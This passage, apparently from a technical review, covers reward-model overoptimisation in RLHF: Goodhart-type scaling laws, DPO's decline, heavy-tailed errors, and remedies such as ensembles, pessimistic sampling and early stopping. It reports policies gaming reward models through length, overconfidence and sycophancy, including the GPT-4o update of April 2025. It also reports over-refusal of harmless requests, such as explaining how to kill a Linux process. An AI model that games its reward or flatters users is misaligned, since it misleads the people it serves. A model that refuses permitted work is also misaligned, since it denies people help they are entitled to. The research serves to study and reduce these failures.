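Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted best, so the formulas describe the data without explaining it. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and the results followed its prediction when they extended the experiment to *n* = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning must be wrong near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at $d = 0$. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

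### What moves the peak

Larger reward models could be optimised further before quality fell. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted every reward-model size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The peak is very sensitive to $b$. In the example above, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raises the gold reward at the peak from 1.79 to 2.24.

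More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons only lowered it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to best-of-n optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

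The researchers tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the larger policy didn't exploit the reward model more.

Divergence is a poor way to compare methods. PPO diverged far more from the reference policy than best-of-n did, both to reach the same gold reward and before the gold reward fell. Best-of-n selects from what the reference policy already writes, so its divergence grows with the logarithm of *n*. PPO changes the policy at every step, and some changes increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward. Without a penalty, PPO's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, though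 PPO's gold reward peaked higher.

Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward. The penalty affected gold reward in the same way as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings, which were mostly defaults.

All these measurements treat the gold model's judgement as the truth, so they leave out the errors that arise when people give labels that don't match what they want, for example by choosing an answer that only looks right. Two reward models may also make more similar errors than a reward model and a person would. Each proxy also stayed frozen, whereas developers can retrain a reward model on new comparisons as the policy changes.

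### Plateaus and falls in recent runs

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with open models and found a plateau instead of a clear fall. They trained Qwen and Llama policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps, using RLOO with a KL penalty of β = 0.005. The gold reward was the average score of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. They measured both proxy and gold scores in standard deviations of the starting policies' scores, which put them on a common scale.

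By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward, depending on the policy and reward model. Yet gold reward fell at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In one run it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, so almost all the later gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward.

Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. The gold reward dropped by 0.067 standard deviations after its peak in a run with β = 0.001, but by at most 0.007 in runs with β = 0.01 and 0.05, which supports this explanation. However, these were single runs, and the differences are small enough that chance could explain them. The explanation still fits the finding that a penalty acts like early stopping, since a policy that stops changing near the peak doesn't reach the point where the gold reward falls.

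Quality still falls in some cases, including with rubric rewards. In one run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy and gold scores on a set of hard medical questions rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600 the proxy score had reached 72%, and the gap between them had widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. The gold score fell most on questions from a different source than the training prompts. On science questions, which were one such case, it fell 22 points from its peak.

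### Why the curve turns

Optimising against an imperfect reward model doesn't always lower quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy differing from the gold reward only by a constant does no harm under best-of-n. The effect of an error depends on which completions the proxy misscores.

Gao and colleagues discuss their curves in terms of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They use Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, which has four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

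Regressional Goodhart comes from random noise. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold reward $G$ plus an independent error $e$, and that both follow normal distributions with means $\bar{G}$ and $\bar{e}$. Among completions with proxy score $p$, the average gold reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid G + e = p] = \bar{G} + (p - \bar{G} - \bar{e})\,\frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

If the gold reward has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.25, the fraction is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. A completion that scores 3 points above average is then expected to be only 2.4 points better than average, because high scores tend to include positive errors. Economists call this effect the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

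The fraction stays positive however noisy the proxy is, so a higher proxy score always means a higher gold reward on average. Regressional error can therefore make the curve less steep, but it can't make it fall. If the noise were constant and independent, the same share of the proxy gain would be false throughout training. In the run that Wang and colleagues describe in most detail, that share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, so such noise can't have been the only source of error.

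Extremal Goodhart can make quality fall. It arises when optimisation produces completions unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, suppose longer answers were always better in the comparisons. The reward model learns to reward length, and the policy produces longer and longer answers, well past the point where extra length helps. The reward model's error is then largest on the completions that the policy moves towards, so it is no longer independent noise.

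Gao and colleagues suggest that regressional error mainly explains why the gold reward starts with a smaller slope than the proxy reward, and that extremal error mainly explains $b$. On this reading, $b$ is smaller for larger reward models because they stay accurate on a wider range of text. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't measure the two kinds of error separately.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. The researchers expected its effect on the curve to resemble that of regressional error. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy actively manipulates the proxy. The researchers thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the laws may not hold for stronger ones.

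*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways the gold reward can change as best-of-n draws more samples: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper's theorem that no other pattern is possible for any bounded gold reward is too strong. Suppose that completions between the 50th and 99th percentiles of proxy score have a gold reward of 1, as do the top one in a million, and that all others have 0. The expected gold reward then rises from 0.49 for one sample to 0.90 for ten, falls to almost 0 for a thousand, and rises to almost 1 for ten million. The theorem holds if the gold reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Without that condition, a developer who sees the gold reward start to fall can't be sure that it would keep falling.

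### When rare errors are enormous

A limit on KL divergence is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this limit can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

Their construction changes the policy very little. The new policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time, but occasionally produces a completion whose score is enormous. Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Scores above 1,000 then have a total probability of one in a billion, and they average 1,500. A policy that produces such completions 1% of the time raises its average score by about 15, at a cost of

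$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99 \ln 0.99 \approx 0.15 \text{ nats}$$

If the policy instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 attempts, the average score still rises by about 15, but the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. We can reach any average score with almost no divergence by making the high scores larger and rarer. If those scores are errors, the completions that receive them may not be any good, and the policy's other completions are no better than they were at the start.

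With a light tail, the same method requires a large KL divergence. If the chance of a score above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, raising the average score by about 10 takes about 10 nats, and aiming for rarer completions doesn't reduce that amount.

The exact solution for the penalised objective is also undefined when the reward is heavy-tailed, because it divides by $Z(x)$, the reference policy's average of $\exp(r/\beta)$, which is then infinite for every β. Real reward models' scores can't be strictly heavy-tailed, because a length limit leaves only finitely many texts, but they could resemble a heavy-tailed distribution over the range relevant to optimisation.

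Kwa and colleagues tested whether reward model scores have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with one of them, Starling 7B. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although the results for Starling on random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences also found nothing dangerous. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so it can't exclude worse cases.

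The theorem shows that bad policies with low divergence exist. Training may not find them, because a policy can't learn to repeat a completion that it never samples. Bounded rewards, such as a score of 0 or 1 from checking a completion against an answer key, avoid the problem.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and the gold reward has no upper limit, the best penalised policy reaches any level of gold reward as β shrinks towards zero. This makes the fall in gold reward that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured look puzzling, since the open reward models tested seem light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that errors depend on quality, because completions with high errors tend to have features that people dislike. They can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

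Proxy errors that depend on the gold reward can do harm even if they average zero at every level of quality. Suppose the gold reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact except for completions within one standard deviation of average quality, where it adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from this noisy middle group, so strong selection on the proxy leaves the gold reward no more than one standard deviation above average, even though much better completions exist and the proxy scores them correctly.

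### The same curve without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the quality of its policies still rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studies Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained with seven values of β to summarise Reddit posts. It measures quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

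"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" tests DPO and two related methods, SLiC and IPO. All three compute their loss from the gap between the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, but each uses a different function of that gap. SLiC stops widening the gap once it reaches a fixed size, while IPO penalises any gap wider or narrower than a target.

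For all three methods, win rates generally rose with KL divergence and then fell. With weak penalties, most runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The model had not seen any comparison twice by then, so repeated training on the same examples can't have caused the decline.

The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. In DPO the same network supplies both the policy and the implied reward, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model. These results are therefore consistent with the PPO experiments, where a larger reward model helped but the policy's size hardly affected the peak.

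The formula $d(a - b \log d)$ also fitted these win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in $d$, the best-of-n form, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a curve with a single peak, but either law could describe it.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to DPO's loss, which many different policies can minimise. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference policy makes the first two equally likely. One person preferred the first answer to the second, another preferred the second to the first, and nobody saw the third. The loss is lowest whenever the trained policy gives the first two equal probability, whatever that probability is. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give the same loss as 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, so training can move most of the probability to the third answer, which nobody has judged.

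PPO's penalty would discourage such a shift, but DPO's loss is computed only on the answers in its dataset. In a small artificial problem with a single comparison, the researchers confirmed that DPO, IPO and SLiC all gave substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while the probability of the two compared sequences fell.

The usual training statistics don't show that quality is falling. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately the implied rewards predicted people's choices had almost no relation to the win rate. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the fall in quality.

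### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that more comparisons help, but they had no formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If a reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy has a KL budget of $K$ nats, the largest possible gain in gold reward is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

The gain grows with the square root of the budget until $K$ reaches about $\log M$. After that, only more data can raise the gain, and very slowly.

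In the theoretical model, the gold rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. The proof establishes two limits on the gain.

The limit from the budget uses a general inequality about KL divergence. For every positive number $t$, a policy with budget $K$ gains at most

$$\frac{K}{t} + \frac{t \sigma^2}{2}$$

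Choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ makes this as small as possible and gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, the same as the gain from shifting a normal distribution.

The limit from the data comes from counting. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and they carry no information about any other response. On average, about $2pM$ of the compared responses suit the prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of them. The best of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above the mean. Combining the two limits gives

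$$\text{gain} \leq \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

If every response suited every prompt, 600 comparisons would allow a gain of up to 3.8σ, and 500 times as many (300,000) would allow up to 5.2σ, only 37% more.

To show that a policy can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues choose about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair to rank them fully. The policy then draws about $e^K$ of the suitable ones at random and keeps the highest-ranked, as in best-of-n. Because every pair must be compared, the number of ranked responses grows only with the square root of $M$. Its logarithm is about half of $\log M$, so for large budgets the gain falls short of the upper limit by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$. With noisy labels, the method still works if the policy ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win, but it needs more data.

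The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model as the gold model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and formed 300 pairs of responses for each. They increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then applied best-of-n with each proxy to 128 new prompts, using up to 8,192 samples (about 8 nats by the formula), and recorded the highest average gold reward.

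For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The first two fit almost equally well because $\log M$ only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root is almost linear over that range.

When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy (95.4% against 95.1%). With exact labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better than the alternatives for the two larger proxies (98.9% and 97.2%). The results therefore rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but the evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ comes mainly from the larger proxies.

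The theory also doesn't explain why gold reward falls, because its limit only levels off when the data run out. In the construction that comes close to the limit, the proxy score of a response is its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. Any policy's average proxy reward then equals its average gold reward, so proxy reward can't rise while gold reward falls. The law describes the best use of a set of comparisons, but a trained network also gives confident scores to responses unlike any it has seen.

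No one has yet tested the law on a trained policy or with human labels. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and also reweighted the same 8,192 responses by $\exp(r/\beta)$, which approximates the exact solution of the penalised problem. The fits were nearly identical, but both methods only choose among responses that the reference policy wrote. PPO needs much more divergence for the same gain, so a budget near $\log M$ that suits best-of-n could stop a PPO run well before its peak.

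## What models learn to exploit, and what limits it

In one-step RLHF, a policy can raise its score only by changing the text it generates, because it can't alter the reward model or choose its prompts. Over-optimisation therefore appears as a change in length, format or tone, or in how readily the model agrees or refuses. Such a change often starts from a weak pattern in people's comparisons, which the reward model learns and the policy exaggerates.

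### Length and formatting

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) traced several of these changes from the comparisons to the finished policy. In a dataset of Reddit summaries, people slightly preferred longer ones. RLHF doubled the length of the policy's summaries, making them much longer than the summaries people had preferred. It also doubled the amount of text they shared with the original post, although people had only slightly preferred copying.

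Counting how often a feature appears in the comparisons doesn't always predict whether the policy will overuse it. In a dataset of helpful conversations, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers used a list format, but after training, about half of the policy's answers did.

Length can also explain much of RLHF's apparent benefit. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning. Language models used as judges often prefer long answers too, so evaluations that use them can have the same error as the reward model. When the AlpacaEval benchmark corrected for length, its agreement with people's votes on the Arena website rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

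The effect persists in newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO training with a reward model doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. GRPO's division of the loss by answer length may also have contributed. GR³, a modified method that rescales the reward, raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with an average length of 1,178 tokens, so the improvement didn't require longer answers.

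Reward models don't all favour length, however. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on pairs of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. An older model, DeBERTa, chose the right solution 83.7% of the time when that solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The other four did better when the right solution was concise. A policy trained against one of those four might learn to write answers that are too short.

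### Confident tone

A confident answer can look better than a hedged one, particularly to a rater who doesn't check the facts. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that penalizing long answers can make a policy overconfident. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted up to 8 points of reward per 100 tokens.

| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
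|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that it discouraged hedging, which takes up tokens and isn't favoured by reward models. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice results would have concluded that the training had worked.

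### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse the user's beliefs even when they are false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace it from people's comparisons of answers to the policy. They cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that people more often prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

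A small preference is enough. Suppose a user states a false belief and the reference policy agrees 20% of the time. Raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction in 55% of comparisons. A reward model that fits these choices exactly scores agreeing answers higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The best policy with a KL penalty then multiplies the odds of agreement by

$$\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

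At β = 0.1, this factor is 7.4, and agreement rises from 20% to 65%. At β = 0.05, it rises to 93%.

When answers within each group have different scores, the factor becomes the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers divided by its average over corrections. β can then determine whether agreement rises or falls. Suppose one in ten agreeing answers loses to a correction 99% of the time, while the other nine still win 55% of the time. Agreeing answers now score 0.28 lower than corrections on average. With a very strong penalty of β = 5, agreement falls slightly, to 19.6%. At β = 0.1, it rises to 63%, because the policy drops the agreeing answers that usually lose and produces more of the others.

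Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each prompt, they compared the scores of 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As *n* grew, best-of-*n* sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic than a supervised model.

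Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they don't test this.

### Over-refusal

A policy can also learn to refuse harmless requests. For example, the Llama 2 model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* reports that Claude 2.1 gave a similar refusal when a user asked how to kill all Python processes on a server.

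Over-refusal likely starts with comparisons in which raters correctly prefer refusals of dangerous requests. Many of those requests contain words such as "kill", so the reward model may learn to favour refusal whenever such a word appears. The policy then refuses these requests regardless of context. But Lambert cautions against blaming RLHF alone, because developers' data guidelines and the model's system prompt (its standing instructions) also affect refusals.

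Over-refusal has become less prominent since 2023. Lambert reports that developers now target a narrower set of harms and have benchmarks for detecting needless refusals. The usual remedy is to change the training data, for example by including harmless requests that use alarming words.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Many ChatGPT users encountered sycophancy when OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. Lambert quotes an example in which a user claimed to be both a god and a prophet, and the model praised the claim as "incredibly powerful". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

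OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the use of memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above an agreeing answer, while a new signal, user ratings, scores the agreeing answer 2 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 80% and user ratings 20%, the correction leads by 0.4 points. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the agreeing answer leads by 0.2 points, so the policy learns to agree with users instead of correcting them, even though neither signal has changed.

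Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update based on the other results. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B tests were a weak check because their measures included thumbs ratings, the same kind of data the new reward used. An answer that wins approval by agreeing with the user does well on both the tests and the reward. The ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy in that situation.

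By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o on Monday; the rollback took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behavioural problems could now block a launch.

OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". It didn't publish the weights or the results of removing each change separately, so it's unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

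### New comparisons and a retrained reward model

As the policy moves away from the completions that the reward model learned from, developers can collect comparisons of its new completions, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their law for reinforcement learning, in which the gold reward is $d(a - b \log d)$ and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. If *k* rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, the total gold reward is

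$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b \log d) + b\,d \log k$$

The last term is the gain from retraining. With the coefficients from the earlier example, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, the gold reward in a single run peaks at 1.8, when $d$ = 4.5. Covering the same distance in four rounds would add about 2.5 to the gold reward.

The formula implies that *k* rounds, each run to its own peak, would yield *k* times the reward of one round. Reward can't keep growing this way indefinitely. The result depends heavily on the assumptions that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested over repeated rounds. They expect the gain to stop growing beyond some number of rounds and the law to fail when each round is very short.

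Retraining also can't remove a bias in the raters' judgements. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons still scores agreement higher, because the raters prefer it. More comparisons from the same raters would only measure that preference more precisely.

### Ensembles of reward models

Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Averaging reduces the errors that are independent across models, but not the errors they share. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, each with a variance of 0.25. One model has a total error variance of 0.5, and an average of five has 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3. Adding more models can't bring it below 0.25.

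A more cautious ensemble lowers the score when its members disagree, for example by using their lowest score. This requires the members to score on a common scale. Comparisons determine only the differences between a model's scores on the same prompt, so one model might add 10 to all its scores on a prompt and never have the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in each comparison close to zero.

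In one study, researchers pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

This disagreement made ensembles useful. With best-of-n on Reddit summaries, the summaries selected by a single reward model beat the supervised model's 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. An ensemble of five reward models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%.

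But summaries doubled in length and lists became more common even with an ensemble of reward models from different pretraining runs. All the models favoured the same features, so they agreed even when they were wrong. In 2023, Coste and colleagues had argued that ensembles effectively mitigate reward hacking. They used artificial labels, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and looked for specific exploits.

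Later work has made ensembles more efficient or more flexible. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share most of their parameters, and others that average the parameters of several reward models into one. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) adjusts the weights of generative reward models and reports less reward hacking on mathematics and questions about images. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembling mitigates reward hacking, which is consistent with ensembles reducing it but not eliminating it.

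### Pessimism about rare completions

A reward model can be accurate on average and still score a few completions far too high. Suppose it does this for 1% of sampled completions, and these outscore all the others. Best-of-n sampling then returns one of them 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% of the time with 500.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure how strongly a policy concentrates on completions that were rare under the reference policy. For one prompt, the measure is

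$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

$\kappa$ equals 1 if the policy hasn't changed. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's completions. The average size of its error on the new policy's completions is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{\kappa}$. Increasing $\kappa$ from 1 to 4, for example, doubles this bound. For best-of-$n$ with many samples, $\kappa$ can reach about $n/2$.

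Pessimism means assuming that a poorly covered completion may be worse than its score. Huang and colleagues implement this with a penalty on κ, known as a chi-squared penalty. If its coefficient is η, the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \max\left\{0,\; \frac{r(x, y) - \nu(x)}{\eta}\right\}$$

where $\nu(x)$ is chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. A completion's probability grows in a straight line with its score, whereas it grows exponentially under a KL penalty.

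In an example with three completions, A, B and C, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and the gold rewards are 0, 1 and 0.2. At η = 0.7, the chi-squared penalty gives probabilities of 0, 0.43 and 0.57 and an expected gold reward of 0.54. The best result under any KL penalty is about 0.40. The chi-squared penalty removes A, the worst completion, before it moves most of B's probability to C, but it still gives the overrated C more probability than B.

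Huang and colleagues sample from this policy without any training. They estimate $\nu(x)$ using completions from the reference policy, then draw more completions and accept each with probability proportional to its weight in the formula. In their theory, even with the best choice of $n$, best-of-n can fall short of a good comparison policy by order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. The pessimistic method reduces this shortfall to order $\varepsilon$, which is the best possible. Ignoring constants, the two shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001 when $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

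On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, while the pessimistic method's accuracy didn't fall. But η still needs tuning, and its ideal value depends on the reward model's unknown error. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes another regularised version that doesn't get worse with more samples but otherwise performs much like best-of-n. The researchers expect best-of-n to remain dominant where this protection isn't needed.

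### Penalties other than KL divergence

Developers could also use a chi-squared penalty during training. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Correlated Proxies*, published by Laidlaw and colleagues in 2025, for a guarantee about limiting the policy in a way that prevents reward hacking. In the one-step problem, we can derive a guarantee from the correlation between proxy and gold rewards. Let $q$ be this correlation, assumed positive, on the reference policy's completions, and measure both rewards in standard deviations there. Then

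$$\text{gold gain} \;\geq\; \frac{\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1 - q^2)(\kappa - 1)}}{q}$$

The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the gold reward and an uncorrelated remainder. The policy can raise the remainder's average by at most the square root in the formula. With $q$ = 0.9, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a gold gain of at least 0.63 if κ = 2, but doesn't guarantee any gain if κ = 7.

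A policy's KL divergence can be small even when its large κ indicates danger. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, 1% of the policy's completions came from a set whose total reference probability was one in a billion. The policy's KL divergence was only 0.15 nats, but its κ was about 100,000.

The guarantee is hard to use after long training, though, because κ is at least $e^{D_{\text{KL}}}$. A policy 20 nats from the reference has a κ of at least 485 million. Its errors may still be small, but the formula can't show this.

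A penalty can target a particular exploit instead. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops agreement from rising above its starting rate. In the example with a 55% preference for agreement, subtracting 0.2 from the reward for agreeing answers returns the rate of agreement to its original 20%. They didn't test this correction in training. It requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

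Another limit is that suppressing one feature can push the policy towards others, as happened when the length penalty made a model overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for model and prompt. A length penalty might therefore favour sycophancy, although sycophancy did not increase significantly in their own training runs.

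Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers may not reveal the problem. Lamparth and colleagues re-evaluated a published length correction on five reward models. Across all answers to AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction. For three of them, the correlation was stronger than before.

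They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even with gold rewards. The same corrected reward model can help one starting policy and harm another. They recommend optimising against the corrected model and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

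### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training when an independent measure of quality stops rising. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one model to supply the reward and the other to measure progress. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in the first model's score no longer came with gains in the second's.

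A second reward model is cheap to run, but it may share the first one's errors, as the models in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles did. New human judgements avoid errors that only the networks make, but they are noisy. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and reducing this to 1 point takes 2,500 comparisons. At about a dollar each, those would cost about $2,500 per checkpoint.

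The judges also need to look for the right things, because people who share the raters' preference for agreement will approve of a sycophantic model, as the users in OpenAI's A/B tests seemed to. Stopping early, like a KL penalty, limits the effect of the reward model's mistakes but can't correct them.

### Which remedies depend on the one-step form

Best-of-n and Huang and colleagues' pessimistic sampling both need many completions of the same prompt. The one-step form makes these easy to collect, because a program can reuse the prompt and discard completions without consequences.

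Retraining, ensembles and early stopping would work in any setting with a learned reward, and penalties on particular features, such as length or agreement, also work in other settings. The fixed prompt set makes retraining and early stopping easier. For retraining, developers can collect comparisons on the same prompts after each round, so differences between rounds come from the policy and not from a change in prompts. For early stopping, they can test every checkpoint on the same held-out prompts, which removes some of the noise from the comparison.

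## When a completion does change what comes next

In one-step RLHF, a training program can reuse a prompt or discard a completion because nothing else depends on what the model wrote. But in a conversation, the user's next message depends on the model's reply. Similarly, when a model runs a program or searches the web, the result comes back as new text that the model has to act on. In both cases, the distribution of the next prompt depends on what the model wrote instead of always being $\mathcal{D}$, so the training problem needs state transitions again.

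### One message as one step

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, divide an episode into turns. Each turn consists of an incoming message $q_n$, from a user or a tool, and the model's reply $a_n$. The state is the whole history up to the latest incoming message:

$$s_n = (q_1, a_1, \ldots, q_{n-1}, a_{n-1}, q_n)$$

The action is the whole reply. The transition adds the reply to the history, followed by the next incoming message, which has probability $P(q_{n+1} \mid s_n, a_n)$. An episode of $N$ turns therefore has the probability

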